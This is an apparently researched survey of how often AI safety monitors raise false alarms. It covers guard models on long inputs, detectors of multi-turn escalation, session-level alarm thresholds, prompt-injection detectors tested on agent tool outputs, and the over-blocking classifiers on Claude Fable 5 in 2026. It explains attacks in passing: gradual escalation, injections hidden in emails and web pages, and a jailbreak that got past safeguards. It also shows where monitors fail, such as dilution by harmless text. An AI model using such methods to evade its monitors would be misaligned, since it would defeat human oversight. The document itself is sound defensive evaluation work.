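Length mattered far more in a test with much longer inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short safe and unsafe texts inside harmless Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 15 guards, counting strict and loose settings separately. Average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. When copies of the unsafe text replaced the Wikipedia text, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution by harmless text explains most of the loss.

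The average false-positive rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues describe as flat, but the rates of individual guards changed much more. The rate fell for 11 of the 15 guards, by about eight points on average. PolyGuard's, for example, fell from 33% to 22%. The rate rose for the other four, reaching 43% for WildGuard and 46% for one of Nvidia's guards. These four often produced output that the test software could not read as a verdict, and the study counted such output on safe texts as false alarms. In real use, unreadable output causes a false alarm only if the operator blocks requests when the monitor fails.

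Chen and colleagues also tried splitting the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole input if the guard flagged any piece. This restored much of the lost recall, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pieces, as it does with the number of exchanges. An input of 32,768 words splits into 256 pieces of 128 words. If the guard had an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging each piece, the whole input would have a 12% chance of a false alarm.

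The main test probably understates how many false alarms splitting causes, because Chen and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia passage that any guard in a group flagged. When they used real WildChat conversations as the surrounding text, splitting, combined with rules for when to use it, raised a joint measure of precision and recall from 47 to 71 out of 100, so false alarms didn't cancel the benefit. But the test set contained many unsafe texts, and precision would be much lower on live traffic.

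### Guard models with more of the conversation

Giving a guard more of the conversation can raise or lower its false-positive rate. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail on legal requests alone and as part of conversations. With the conversation included, the rate fell from 10.8% to 4.3% on one set and from 5.4% to 0.9% on another, but rose from 2.0% to 4.0% on a third.

An earlier turn can change the correct verdict on a prompt, unlike an unrelated encyclopedia passage. The guard described in *GLiGuard* (2026) reads each prompt separately, but annotators labelled some of its test prompts, such as "Yes, that is the one", unsafe after reading the whole conversation. Earlier turns may also show that an alarming question is harmless. Testers who add earlier turns therefore need people to judge each conversation as a whole, because a changed verdict may be a correction.

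## A detector of gradual escalation tested on harmless conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful request over a whole conversation so that no single message looks dangerous. The attacker might ask for a forbidden procedure in small pieces, or begin with history or fiction and narrow the questions until the model supplies something it would have refused at the start. A monitor that judges each exchange alone will miss many of these attacks, so researchers have built monitors that score the whole session for signs of escalation. Harmless conversations often show the same signs, above all when the user changes subject.

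### Three signals of escalation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* calls this kind of gradual danger Conversational Risk Accumulation. Its framework computes three signals after each exchange:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening. A small language model converts the opening request and a summary of the current conversation into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. Drift is (1 − similarity) / 2, so it is 0 when the meaning has not changed at all.
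- **Disclosure** measures how much sensitive detail the model has revealed about people, organisations and places. Restricted details count seven times as much as public ones. The signal also rises faster as a profile fills up, because the formula squares the share of details revealed.
- **Compliance** measures whether the model is refusing less often. The software searches the last six replies for phrases that signal refusal or hedging, then fits a straight line to the results. On 200 test snippets, this keyword method agreed with Llama Guard's verdicts no more than chance would predict.

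The simplest version of the detector adds the signals together:

risk score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance

A session's score is the highest value this sum reaches after any exchange. The full learned detector replaces the sum with a small neural network that takes the three signals and a few other features, such as the length of each reply, as input. One variant is trained with an extra penalty that discourages the network from learning features specific to one kind of attack.

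### How a harmless change of subject raises the score

Suppose a novelist asks for help plotting a murder mystery, then asks which poisons a Victorian doctor could have obtained, and finally asks about publishing contracts. The similarities below are invented.

| Current subject | Similarity to the opening | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of the novel | 1.0 | 0 |
| Victorian poisons | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Publishing contracts | 0.1 | 0.45 |

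The contracts are the least dangerous subject but produce the highest drift. An attacker who moves from household chemicals to dangerous mixtures might keep a similarity of 0.7, for a drift of only 0.15. The novelist could not lower the session's score by going back to the plot, because the session keeps its highest score.

The other signals can rise too. If the model hedges about poisons, then answers once it learns the question is for a novel, the compliance signal rises. The disclosure signal may rise as the model names more characters and places.

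*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, has a partial remedy. One part of its risk score multiplies topic drift by the text's similarity to known attacks, so a change of topic to publishing contracts would add almost nothing to the score, though the questions about poisons might still add a lot.

### Harmless twins with the same length and topic

The detectors' training and test data consist of 1,200 generated sessions, each with eight user turns. Half are attacks, and each attack is paired with a harmless session on the same topic. The attacks are of three types: splitting a forbidden request into fragments, gradually getting the model to stop refusing, and collecting details about a person. Because every session has the same number of turns and each pair shares a topic, a detector can't tell attacks from harmless sessions by turn count or topic.

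The twins are much less varied than real conversations. The 1,200 sessions contain 9,600 user messages but only 1,197 different ones, because the generator filled in a small set of templates. The team therefore had GPT-4o-mini write eight rewordings of every template and made a second version with 3,359 different user messages.

The team used AUROC to measure how well each detector separates attacks from harmless sessions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means harmless sessions usually score higher than attacks.

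The table gives results for 120 harmless twins held back from training and for about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. The team set each threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a separate part of the same benchmark version.

| Detector | Benchmark version | AUROC | Harmless twins flagged | ShareGPT flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Original | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Weighted sum | Reworded | 0.569 | 72.5% | 0.0% |
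| Full learned detector | Original | 0.993 | 0.8% | 11.6% |
| Full learned detector | Reworded | 0.829 | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| Variant trained to ignore attack types | Original | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| Variant trained to ignore attack types | Reworded | 0.919 | 17.5% | 0.0% |

The full learned detector flagged one of the 120 original twins and 51 of the reworded ones. Much of its success on the original version therefore came from recognising particular sentences.

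In attacks that collect personal details, the user asks about an invented private person, whereas the user in the harmless twin asks about a historical figure such as Marie Curie or Alan Turing. The name-recognition software found more names in the harmless sessions, which raised their disclosure signal. On this type of attack, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.159, and drift alone ranked every harmless twin above every attack.

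### Conversation length as a giveaway

The team also tested the framework on CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, and found a serious fault in the data. All 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly. Because of this confounder, a detector can score well without having learned anything about danger. The comparison conversations also aren't reliably harmless, since many of them are direct attacks.

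A conversation with one turn can't drift from its opening, so the weighted sum gave nearly all the comparison conversations a score close to zero and reached an AUROC of 0.9999. But the threshold that caught 90% of the attacks was only 0.018. In a first check, the detector flagged all 120 harmless ShareGPT conversations at that threshold.

The team then compared the 750 attacks with 132 harmless ShareGPT conversations that also had three user turns. The AUROC fell to 0.083, so the harmless conversation scored higher than the attack in about 92% of pairs. The team attributes this to the drift signal, which responds to topic variety rather than harm. Ordinary users changed subjects more than the attackers did.

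Other test sets have a weaker form of the same fault. In *DeepContext* (2026), the 800 harmless conversations have a median of 4 turns and a maximum of 18, while the 210 attacks have a median of 7 and a maximum of 49. Any conversation longer than 18 turns in that set must be an attack. CivicShield's 150 harmless conversations have 3 to 10 turns, and its slow-drift attacks have 18 to 25. One of its layers checks for conversations that differ from the harmless ones, partly by turn count. A citizen's 20-turn conversation about a housing application could look abnormal because of its length alone.

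### The ShareGPT results

The framework's main test on real harmless conversations used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to publish. The team kept conversations with 2 to 16 user turns and removed those containing unsafe keywords.

The full learned detector flagged 11.6% of the harmless conversations at the threshold from the original benchmark and 20.0% at the threshold from the reworded one. The reworded attacks were harder to recognise, so catching 90% of them required lowering the threshold from 0.994 to 0.643, and more harmless conversations scored above it. The paper gives conflicting results for the original threshold. Its text gives the rates in the table above, but one of its tables gives 0.0% for the full detector and 60.0% for the variant. The text and that table agree on the results for the reworded benchmark.

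The weighted sum flagged no ShareGPT conversations at either threshold, but that doesn't show it works well, because a monitor that never flags anything would get the same result. Its highest score on any of CoSafe's 750 attacks was 0.688, so a threshold of 0.994 would have missed them all if the team computed the score the same way in both tests. The same detector flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins at that threshold, so its false-positive rate of zero on ShareGPT also depends on the choice of benign set.

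The learned detector also missed most attacks written by people. In a test on the CoSafe attacks and 222 harmless ShareGPT conversations, all with three user turns, it flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations and caught 20.7% of the attacks. The team had set the threshold on generated sessions and did not adjust it for this test.

The variant's false-positive rate of zero is fragile. When the team added two more types of attack to the benchmark and set the thresholds again, the full detector flagged 80% of the ShareGPT conversations and the variant flagged all of them. The team then used the ShareGPT scores to raise the variant's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492, which reduced its false-positive rate from 100% to zero. Such a small gap leaves little room for conversations that differ slightly from these. The team also measured the false-positive rate on the same conversations it used to choose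 the threshold, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones. The reported recall rises from 90% to 100% with this change, but raising a threshold can never increase recall, so the two figures can't both come from the same detector on the same sessions.

The keyword filter probably removed many of the conversations most likely to cause false alarms, such as the novelist's. The limit of 16 user turns excluded long projects, and the results don't show how many of the remaining conversations changed subject. The closest test of a change of subject uses one of the added attack types, in which the user hides a harmful request among long harmless passages. Its harmless twins cover the same mixture of topics without the request. On these sessions, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.255 and the full learned detector had 0.974. That is encouraging for the learned detector, but the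 twins are generated, have only eight turns, and have no separate false-positive rate.

### Other session-level detectors

Another project got even more misleading results from generated harmless conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) adapts a detector called GradSafe to conversations. GradSafe calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model answer "Sure" to a text, and compares this change with the change for known unsafe prompts. The adapted version scores groups of up to three consecutive user messages and keeps the highest score.

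The first benign set had 183 conversations written by Gemini on subjects such as cooking and travel, mostly two turns long. The detector flagged 8.7% of them. At the same threshold, it flagged 90.9% of 2,000 WildChat conversations chosen to match the lengths of the attacks. AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.76. Some of the WildChat conversations contained real attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so some flags were correct, but such attempts are very unlikely to account for most of the flags.

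Even two collections of real conversations can give very different false-positive rates. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The detector wrongly flagged 0.10% of queries in OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and 3.40% of those in WildChat. The choice of test set can also change which of two detectors has the lower rate. In *SpecGuard* (2026), R2-Guard had a higher false-positive rate than SelfDefend on one multi-turn benchmark (16.9% against 11.5%) but a lower one on another (13.7% against 23.8%).

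Reading more of the conversation reduced false alarms for some detectors and made others less accurate. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged any of its turns. The false-positive rate was 51.2% when the detector read each user message alone and 22.0% when it also read the earlier ones, which also improved recall slightly. The percentages imply that the test had only 82 harmless conversations. Sheta and colleagues found the opposite with Llama. At a false-positive rate of 10%, their detector caught 51% of attacks when it scored single messages and 32% when it scored the whole history at once. They suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal. With Qwen2.5, whole-history scoring had the highest AUROC, but at 0.59 it was only slightly better than guessing.

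The detector that Sheta and colleagues tested did worst on gradual attacks. Its three-message version had an AUROC of 0.305 on successful Crescendo-type attacks, which escalate through innocent-looking questions. This means harmless conversations usually scored higher than the attacks, as they did in the length-matched CoSafe test.

The security company Zscaler trained a detector that summarises each message separately and then looks for patterns across the summaries. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested it on 8,182 harmless conversations and 5,856 attacks. Most of the harmless conversations came from public collections. Others were generated to be difficult to distinguish from attacks, and these change topic, grow more complex or run long. The detector flagged 2.8% of the harmless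 conversations and caught 92.1% of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a classifier, flagged 5.8% and caught 78.3%.

A version of the detector that read only message summaries flagged 5.1% of the harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues explain that ordinary step-by-step teaching can resemble escalation in structure. Letting the detector look back at the exact words of each message nearly halved these false alarms.

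The 2.8% is an average over the whole benign set, so the rate for conversations that change subject could be much higher. Conversations in the benchmark have up to 102 messages, but the median is 8, and the detector reads only the last 24. In a long session, the detector would no longer see a novelist's opening explanation after 12 exchanges, but it might still see the questions about poisons. A rate of 2.8% is also high for live use, because if one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of the detector's flags would be correct.

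### Limiting false alarms over a whole session

Each extra check during a session gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of automated systems that grade AI output, repeated an ordinary statistical test as new data arrived. Although nothing had changed in the data, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

Adding up evidence can make the problem worse in long sessions. *SafeDream* (2026) keeps a running total of danger scores:

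new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + current score − baseline)

The scores are logits, and the baseline is the average score in harmless conversations. Suppose the baseline is −6, a toxicologist's harmless exchanges average −5.5, and the alarm goes off when the running total of differences from the baseline reaches 10. The total grows by about 0.5 per exchange and sets off the alarm after about 20 exchanges, although a score of −5.5 means only a 0.4% chance of harm. Even a typical user could eventually set off the alarm, because random rises can accumulate and the total never falls below zero.

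Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold on whole sessions instead of single exchanges. Suppose a company wants to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions and has 999 sessions that reviewers have labelled harmless. Their method then works as follows:

1. Run the monitor after every exchange in all 999 sessions.
2. Record only the highest danger score in each session.
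3. Sort these 999 scores from highest to lowest.
4. Use the tenth-highest score as the threshold, so that nine of the 999 sessions exceed it.
5. In live use, raise an alarm the first time a session's score exceeds the threshold.

The method works because a new harmless session is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 sessions. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a 1% chance of happening. In general, if k of n harmless sessions exceed the threshold, the expected session false-alarm rate is at most (k + 1) / (n + 1). The exchanges within a session don't have to be independent, because each session contributes only one number.

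The 1% is an average over the possible samples of 999 sessions, so an unlucky sample could give a threshold that is too low. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter rule that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence, at most four of the 999 sessions could exceed the threshold. At that level, the rule needs at least 299 harmless sessions for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%, close to what the rule of three gives. With fewer sessions, it sets an infinite threshold and the monitor never flags anything.

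Schirmer and colleagues tested their method with Llama Guard's scores on conversations in which people had tried to make a model behave badly. The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits, but recall stayed below 80%. Setting a threshold can limit false alarms, but it can't improve Llama Guard's scores. The "safe" sessions were ones in which the attack had failed, so they are weak evidence about false alarms for ordinary users.

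The guarantee holds only if future harmless sessions resemble the labelled ones. When they don't, a threshold can fail badly, as shown by the jump from 8.7% to 90.9% that Sheta and colleagues found. The limit also applies only to the average rate over all harmless sessions, so the rate for long ones can be well above the limit.

Sadhuka and colleagues also describe a way to limit false alarms however long a session runs. They designed it to detect when an AI agent is going to fail a task, but the same mathematics applies to detecting danger. After each step, their method calculates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a bad session than in a good one. In a good session, this ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches £100 is at most 1%. Raising an alarm only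 when the ratio reaches 100 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1% over a whole good session.

In practice, the true ratio is unknown, so the method estimates it from labelled sessions. When Schirmer and colleagues applied this version to mathematical solutions written by a Mistral model, it exceeded its false-alarm limit at both the 5% and 10% settings. The method also trains a separate estimator for each step, so using it at the 200th exchange would require many labelled sessions at least that long.

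## Prompt-injection detectors tested on harmless tool outputs

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI agent in text the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a product review. A successful injection can make the agent send money or leak private data, so many developers run a detector on everything the agent's tools return before the agent reads it.

Some of these detectors flag almost no harmless tool outputs while others flag most of them, and a detector's results on ordinary text don't predict which it will do. The tests also tend to contain a far higher share of attacks than an agent would encounter, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use.

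### Replaying the correct tool calls

A tool output is whatever a tool sends back to the agent, such as a list of emails or a confirmation that a payment went through. Measuring false alarms requires outputs known to be harmless. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, took them from two agent benchmarks. The first, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline.

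AgentDojo and τ-bench both come with the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls automatically, with no model choosing the steps, and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. The data contained no injections, so every output was known to be harmless without anyone having to read and label it. The drawback is that a real agent would give the detector more outputs to check, and more varied ones, because it doesn't follow the shortest correct path. It opens the wrong email, repeats a search or gets an error message.

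Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs, because the operator would then either drop the output or stop the task to ask a person. This measure is the session false-alarm rate applied to agent tasks. It may overstate the harm a little, since an agent can sometimes finish without the dropped output.

To measure recall, Liu placed attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier method, which searched each output for the attack's exact text, labelled many injected outputs as harmless because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats outputs. Correct flags on those outputs would have counted as false alarms.

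### Results for 15 detectors

Liu tested 15 detectors at their default thresholds. The ordinary text consists of 7,504 passages from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
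| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| TestSavant | 3.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
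| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

ProtectAI v2 flags only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's, so a developer who tested it only on web pages and emails would not expect so many false alarms on tool outputs. The two Sentinel detectors show the opposite pattern, flagging more than a sixth of ordinary text but hardly any tool outputs. The flagged outputs do not look like attacks. For example, PIGuard gave its highest danger score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Debenedetti and colleagues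 had already found in 2024 that a ProtectAI detector raised too many false alarms and sharply reduced the number of tasks an agent completed.

In roughly five of every six pairs of detectors, the one with the higher false-positive rate on AgentDojo also has the higher rate on τ-bench. But a detector's rate can differ widely between the two benchmarks. Prompt Guard 1 drops from 31.9% on AgentDojo to 4.8% on τ-bench, and Prismor rises from 6.5% to 46.2%. A public benchmark can therefore help a company choose which detectors to try, but the company needs to test them on its own tool outputs to find out how many false alarms it will get.

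Part of the variation comes from formatting. Tool outputs are usually lists of labelled fields rather than prose. When Liu removed the labels from one set of AgentDojo outputs and kept the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught almost the same share of injections. Sheltron accepts a tag identifying a text's source. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's harmless outputs with a generic tag, but 4.4% with the tag for tool outputs.

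A detector that blocked none of AgentDojo's 97 tasks could still have a true blocking rate of about 3%, by the rule of three. Horizon-Labs flagged nothing in AgentDojo but flagged 0.7% of the outputs in τ-bench.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 tool outputs each. If false alarms were independent and every task had that many outputs, a detector with a false-positive rate of p per output would block a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^3.5 of tasks. The table compares this prediction with Liu's counts.

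| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 54% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 60% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 36% | 34% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3% | 3% |

The formula works well at low rates but predicts too many blocked tasks for Prompt Guard 1 and PIGuard, possibly because tasks differ in length. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the mean would still be 3.5, but independent false alarms at PIGuard's rate would block only 59% of tasks. Differences in length can't be the whole explanation, because the first three detectors checked the same tasks and flagged nearly the same share of outputs, yet they blocked between 54% and 69% of tasks. Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must be concentrated in fewer tasks than ProtectAI v2's.

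*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 longer tasks, which average 7.1 steps. It also includes harmless instructions that the agent needs to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. AgentDojo has few of these. With no attacks present, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks without a detector, 36 with Prompt Guard 2, 6 with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI v2.

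Li, Wen and colleagues attribute these losses to detectors that can't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. But length alone could explain most of the losses. At the rates Liu measured on AgentDojo, the formula predicts that either detector would flag something in about 92% of tasks with 7.1 outputs, even if helpful instructions were no harder to classify than other text. Running the same tasks without the helpful instructions would separate the two causes.

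A low rate per tool call can also mean a higher rate per task. *LivePI* (2026) tested a defence on 123 ordinary agent tasks. The defence sent eight tool calls to review (0.89% of the total) and blocked one (0.11%). *LivePI* describes this as little friction, which is true per call, but the nine interventions could have interrupted as many as 7% of the tasks.

Counting completed tasks can hide false alarms too. *WARD* (2026) tested detectors on about 7,600 harmless steps by a web-browsing agent, roughly 9.5 per task. An older detector, the smaller version of WebAgentGuard, flagged 7.2% of them, while *WARD*'s two new detectors flagged about 0.25%. If false alarms were independent, the older detector would interrupt about half of all tasks and the new ones about 2%. Yet the older detector lowered the agent's task completion rate by only 5.9 percentage points. One likely reason is that the agent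 would have failed many of the interrupted tasks anyway.

### How the test mix inflates precision

Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on AgentDojo. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 82.2% of the injected ones. Liu's test set had 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones, so the detector flagged about 355 injected outputs and six harmless ones, a precision of 98%.

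If only one output in 1,000 contained an injection, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 7.6%, because there would be 999 harmless outputs for every injected one instead of 1.35.

Even one in 1,000 may be too high for agents that browse the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 11,700 pages, about one page in 100,000. At that base rate, about one flag in 1,250 would be correct. The true figure for a given agent could be much higher, because attackers can put injections where agents are likely to look. It could also be lower, because some of the instructions Khodayari found were site owners' attempts to protect their content or detect bots.

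The 1% false-positive rate in this example is uncertain because it comes from few distinct outputs. Liu replayed the AgentDojo tasks once for each of three kinds of attack, so the 585 harmless outputs are 195 different outputs counted three times. A 1% rate is about two flags in those 195, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.7%. At one injection in 1,000, precision could range from 2% to more than 20%.

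Those 195 outputs, such as confirmations, have no place for an attacker's text and are also easier than average. The other 144 outputs, which include emails and reviews, appear in this test only with an injection added. The published rates imply that PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged 20% of the 195 easier outputs and about 42% of the other 144 when they were clean. A threshold that flags 1% of confirmations may therefore flag well over 1% of harmless emails. The τ-bench test avoids this problem because its harmless set includes the clean version of every output. Horizon-Labs did well there too, catching every injection at a 1% false-positive rate.

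PIGuard's detection rate depended heavily on its threshold. At the default setting, it caught 73.1% of the injected AgentDojo outputs and flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. On BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with injections, it caught 95.1% at the same 1% false-positive rate. However, its developers had trained it on more than 1,000 examples from BIPIA, and not on the attacks in Liu's test.

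Malware researchers encountered the problem of unrealistic test mixes earlier. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined detectors of malicious Android apps, some with reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect detector scores 1. Estimates of the real share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 19%, and the team chose 10%, but malware made up 86% of the apps in the test where one detector scored 0.99.

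Pendlebury and colleagues trained that detector on apps from 2014, 90% of them malware, and tested it on apps from the next two years. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. They changed the mix only by removing harmless apps, so both tests used the same malware and recall stayed the same. The two scores imply that the detector flagged roughly half of all harmless apps, which barely affected its F1 when only one test app in ten was harmless.

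The test mix matters less for a detector that rarely raises false alarms. When the team trained the same detector on a set with 10% malware, it scored 0.33 on the first mix and 0.32 on the second. It missed most of the malware, but it flagged so few harmless apps that adding more of them barely changed its score.

### Harmless text about security

Even when a test reports false alarms separately, its choice of harmless material can hide them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained several injection detectors and tested them on different kinds of prompts. The best had an F1 of 0.988 on a test set where 53% of prompts were injections, and it flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Shire and Kim calculate that its precision would fall to 7.0% if one prompt in 1,000 were an injection. Its F1 would then be about 0.13.

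They also assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, AI instructions or related subjects. They used a topic filter to select 872 from public collections, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, and wrote the other 600 to resemble injections as closely as possible. In one troublesome request, the user wants help writing instructions for a legal research tool that will resist hijacking. A simple word-based detector gave this an 85% chance of being an injection. Two people checked whether 200 of the 1,472 prompts were harmless and disagreed about only one, so labelling errors can't explain much of the results below.

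The detector with the F1 of 0.988 flagged 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the purpose-written ones. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because the detector gave about a third of the harmless security prompts a danger score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts averaged 22.6%.

Shire and Kim warn that the rates a company would see in use depend on how much of its traffic concerns security, and so would differ from these. If 1% of harmless prompts resembled the public set and the detector flagged 1.2% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate would be about 1.5%. At a security firm where half the harmless prompts resembled the public set, it would be about 16%.

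Shire and Kim then tried to reduce the false alarms by adding 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. The false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The added prompts resembled the ones the team had written for the test, although none appeared in both sets. A developer who tested only on purpose-written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not try training on prompts like the public ones, which might work better.

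A detector that rarely flags ordinary tool outputs can still flag harmless text about security much more often. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and none of τ-bench's, but it flagged 10.2% of Shire and Kim's public prompts and 22.3% of the purpose-written ones. An agent that reads security news or sorts a security team's email would encounter such text constantly. When Google scanned public web pages for injections in 2026, its early experiments produced an overwhelming number of false positives, many from research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection.

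Liu recommends that companies test detectors on their own agents' tool outputs. Such a test would include security articles as often as the agents read them. But real emails and web pages may contain injections, so people would have to check the flagged ones, as with chat logs.

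## Claude Fable 5's safeguards from June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the model's safety monitors to flag many requests that were probably harmless, because it wanted to release the model early and reduce the false alarms later. It reported that the monitors acted in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied greatly between users. In one outside test, the monitors blocked every question on high-school biology and none on mathematics.

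### The launch, the suspension and the updates

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of weapons questions, but Fable 5's classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

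Complaints began within hours. Customers and researchers reported blocks on their first message, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that examples of oversensitive cybersecurity and biology filters were spreading online. AI researchers objected more strongly to a separate, hidden safeguard on their own work. Anthropic agreed on 10 June to make that safeguard visible.

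On 12 June, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

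Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the work in Amazon's report as routine defence. The extra false alarms therefore came from blocking something that Anthropic did not consider especially dangerous.

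Later updates mostly made the safeguards less restrictive. On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, and on 1 September it released Fable 5.1, which raised fewer false alarms in security work. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November and still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need more than these safeguards allow to two recently expanded verification programmes, which offer access to Mythos.

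### Under 5% of sessions

On launch day, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, citing early data. Those data must come mostly from before the general release, and they can't reflect July's stricter coding classifier.

This is a flag rate, like the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its earlier, narrower classifiers. Suppose the true figure was 4% and the classifiers caught every dangerous session. If one session in 1,000 was dangerous, 3.9% of harmless sessions were flagged and only 2.5% of flags were correct. If one in 100 was dangerous, those figures were 3% and 25%. The first case is closer to what one would expect from a company that was deliberately blocking most biology.

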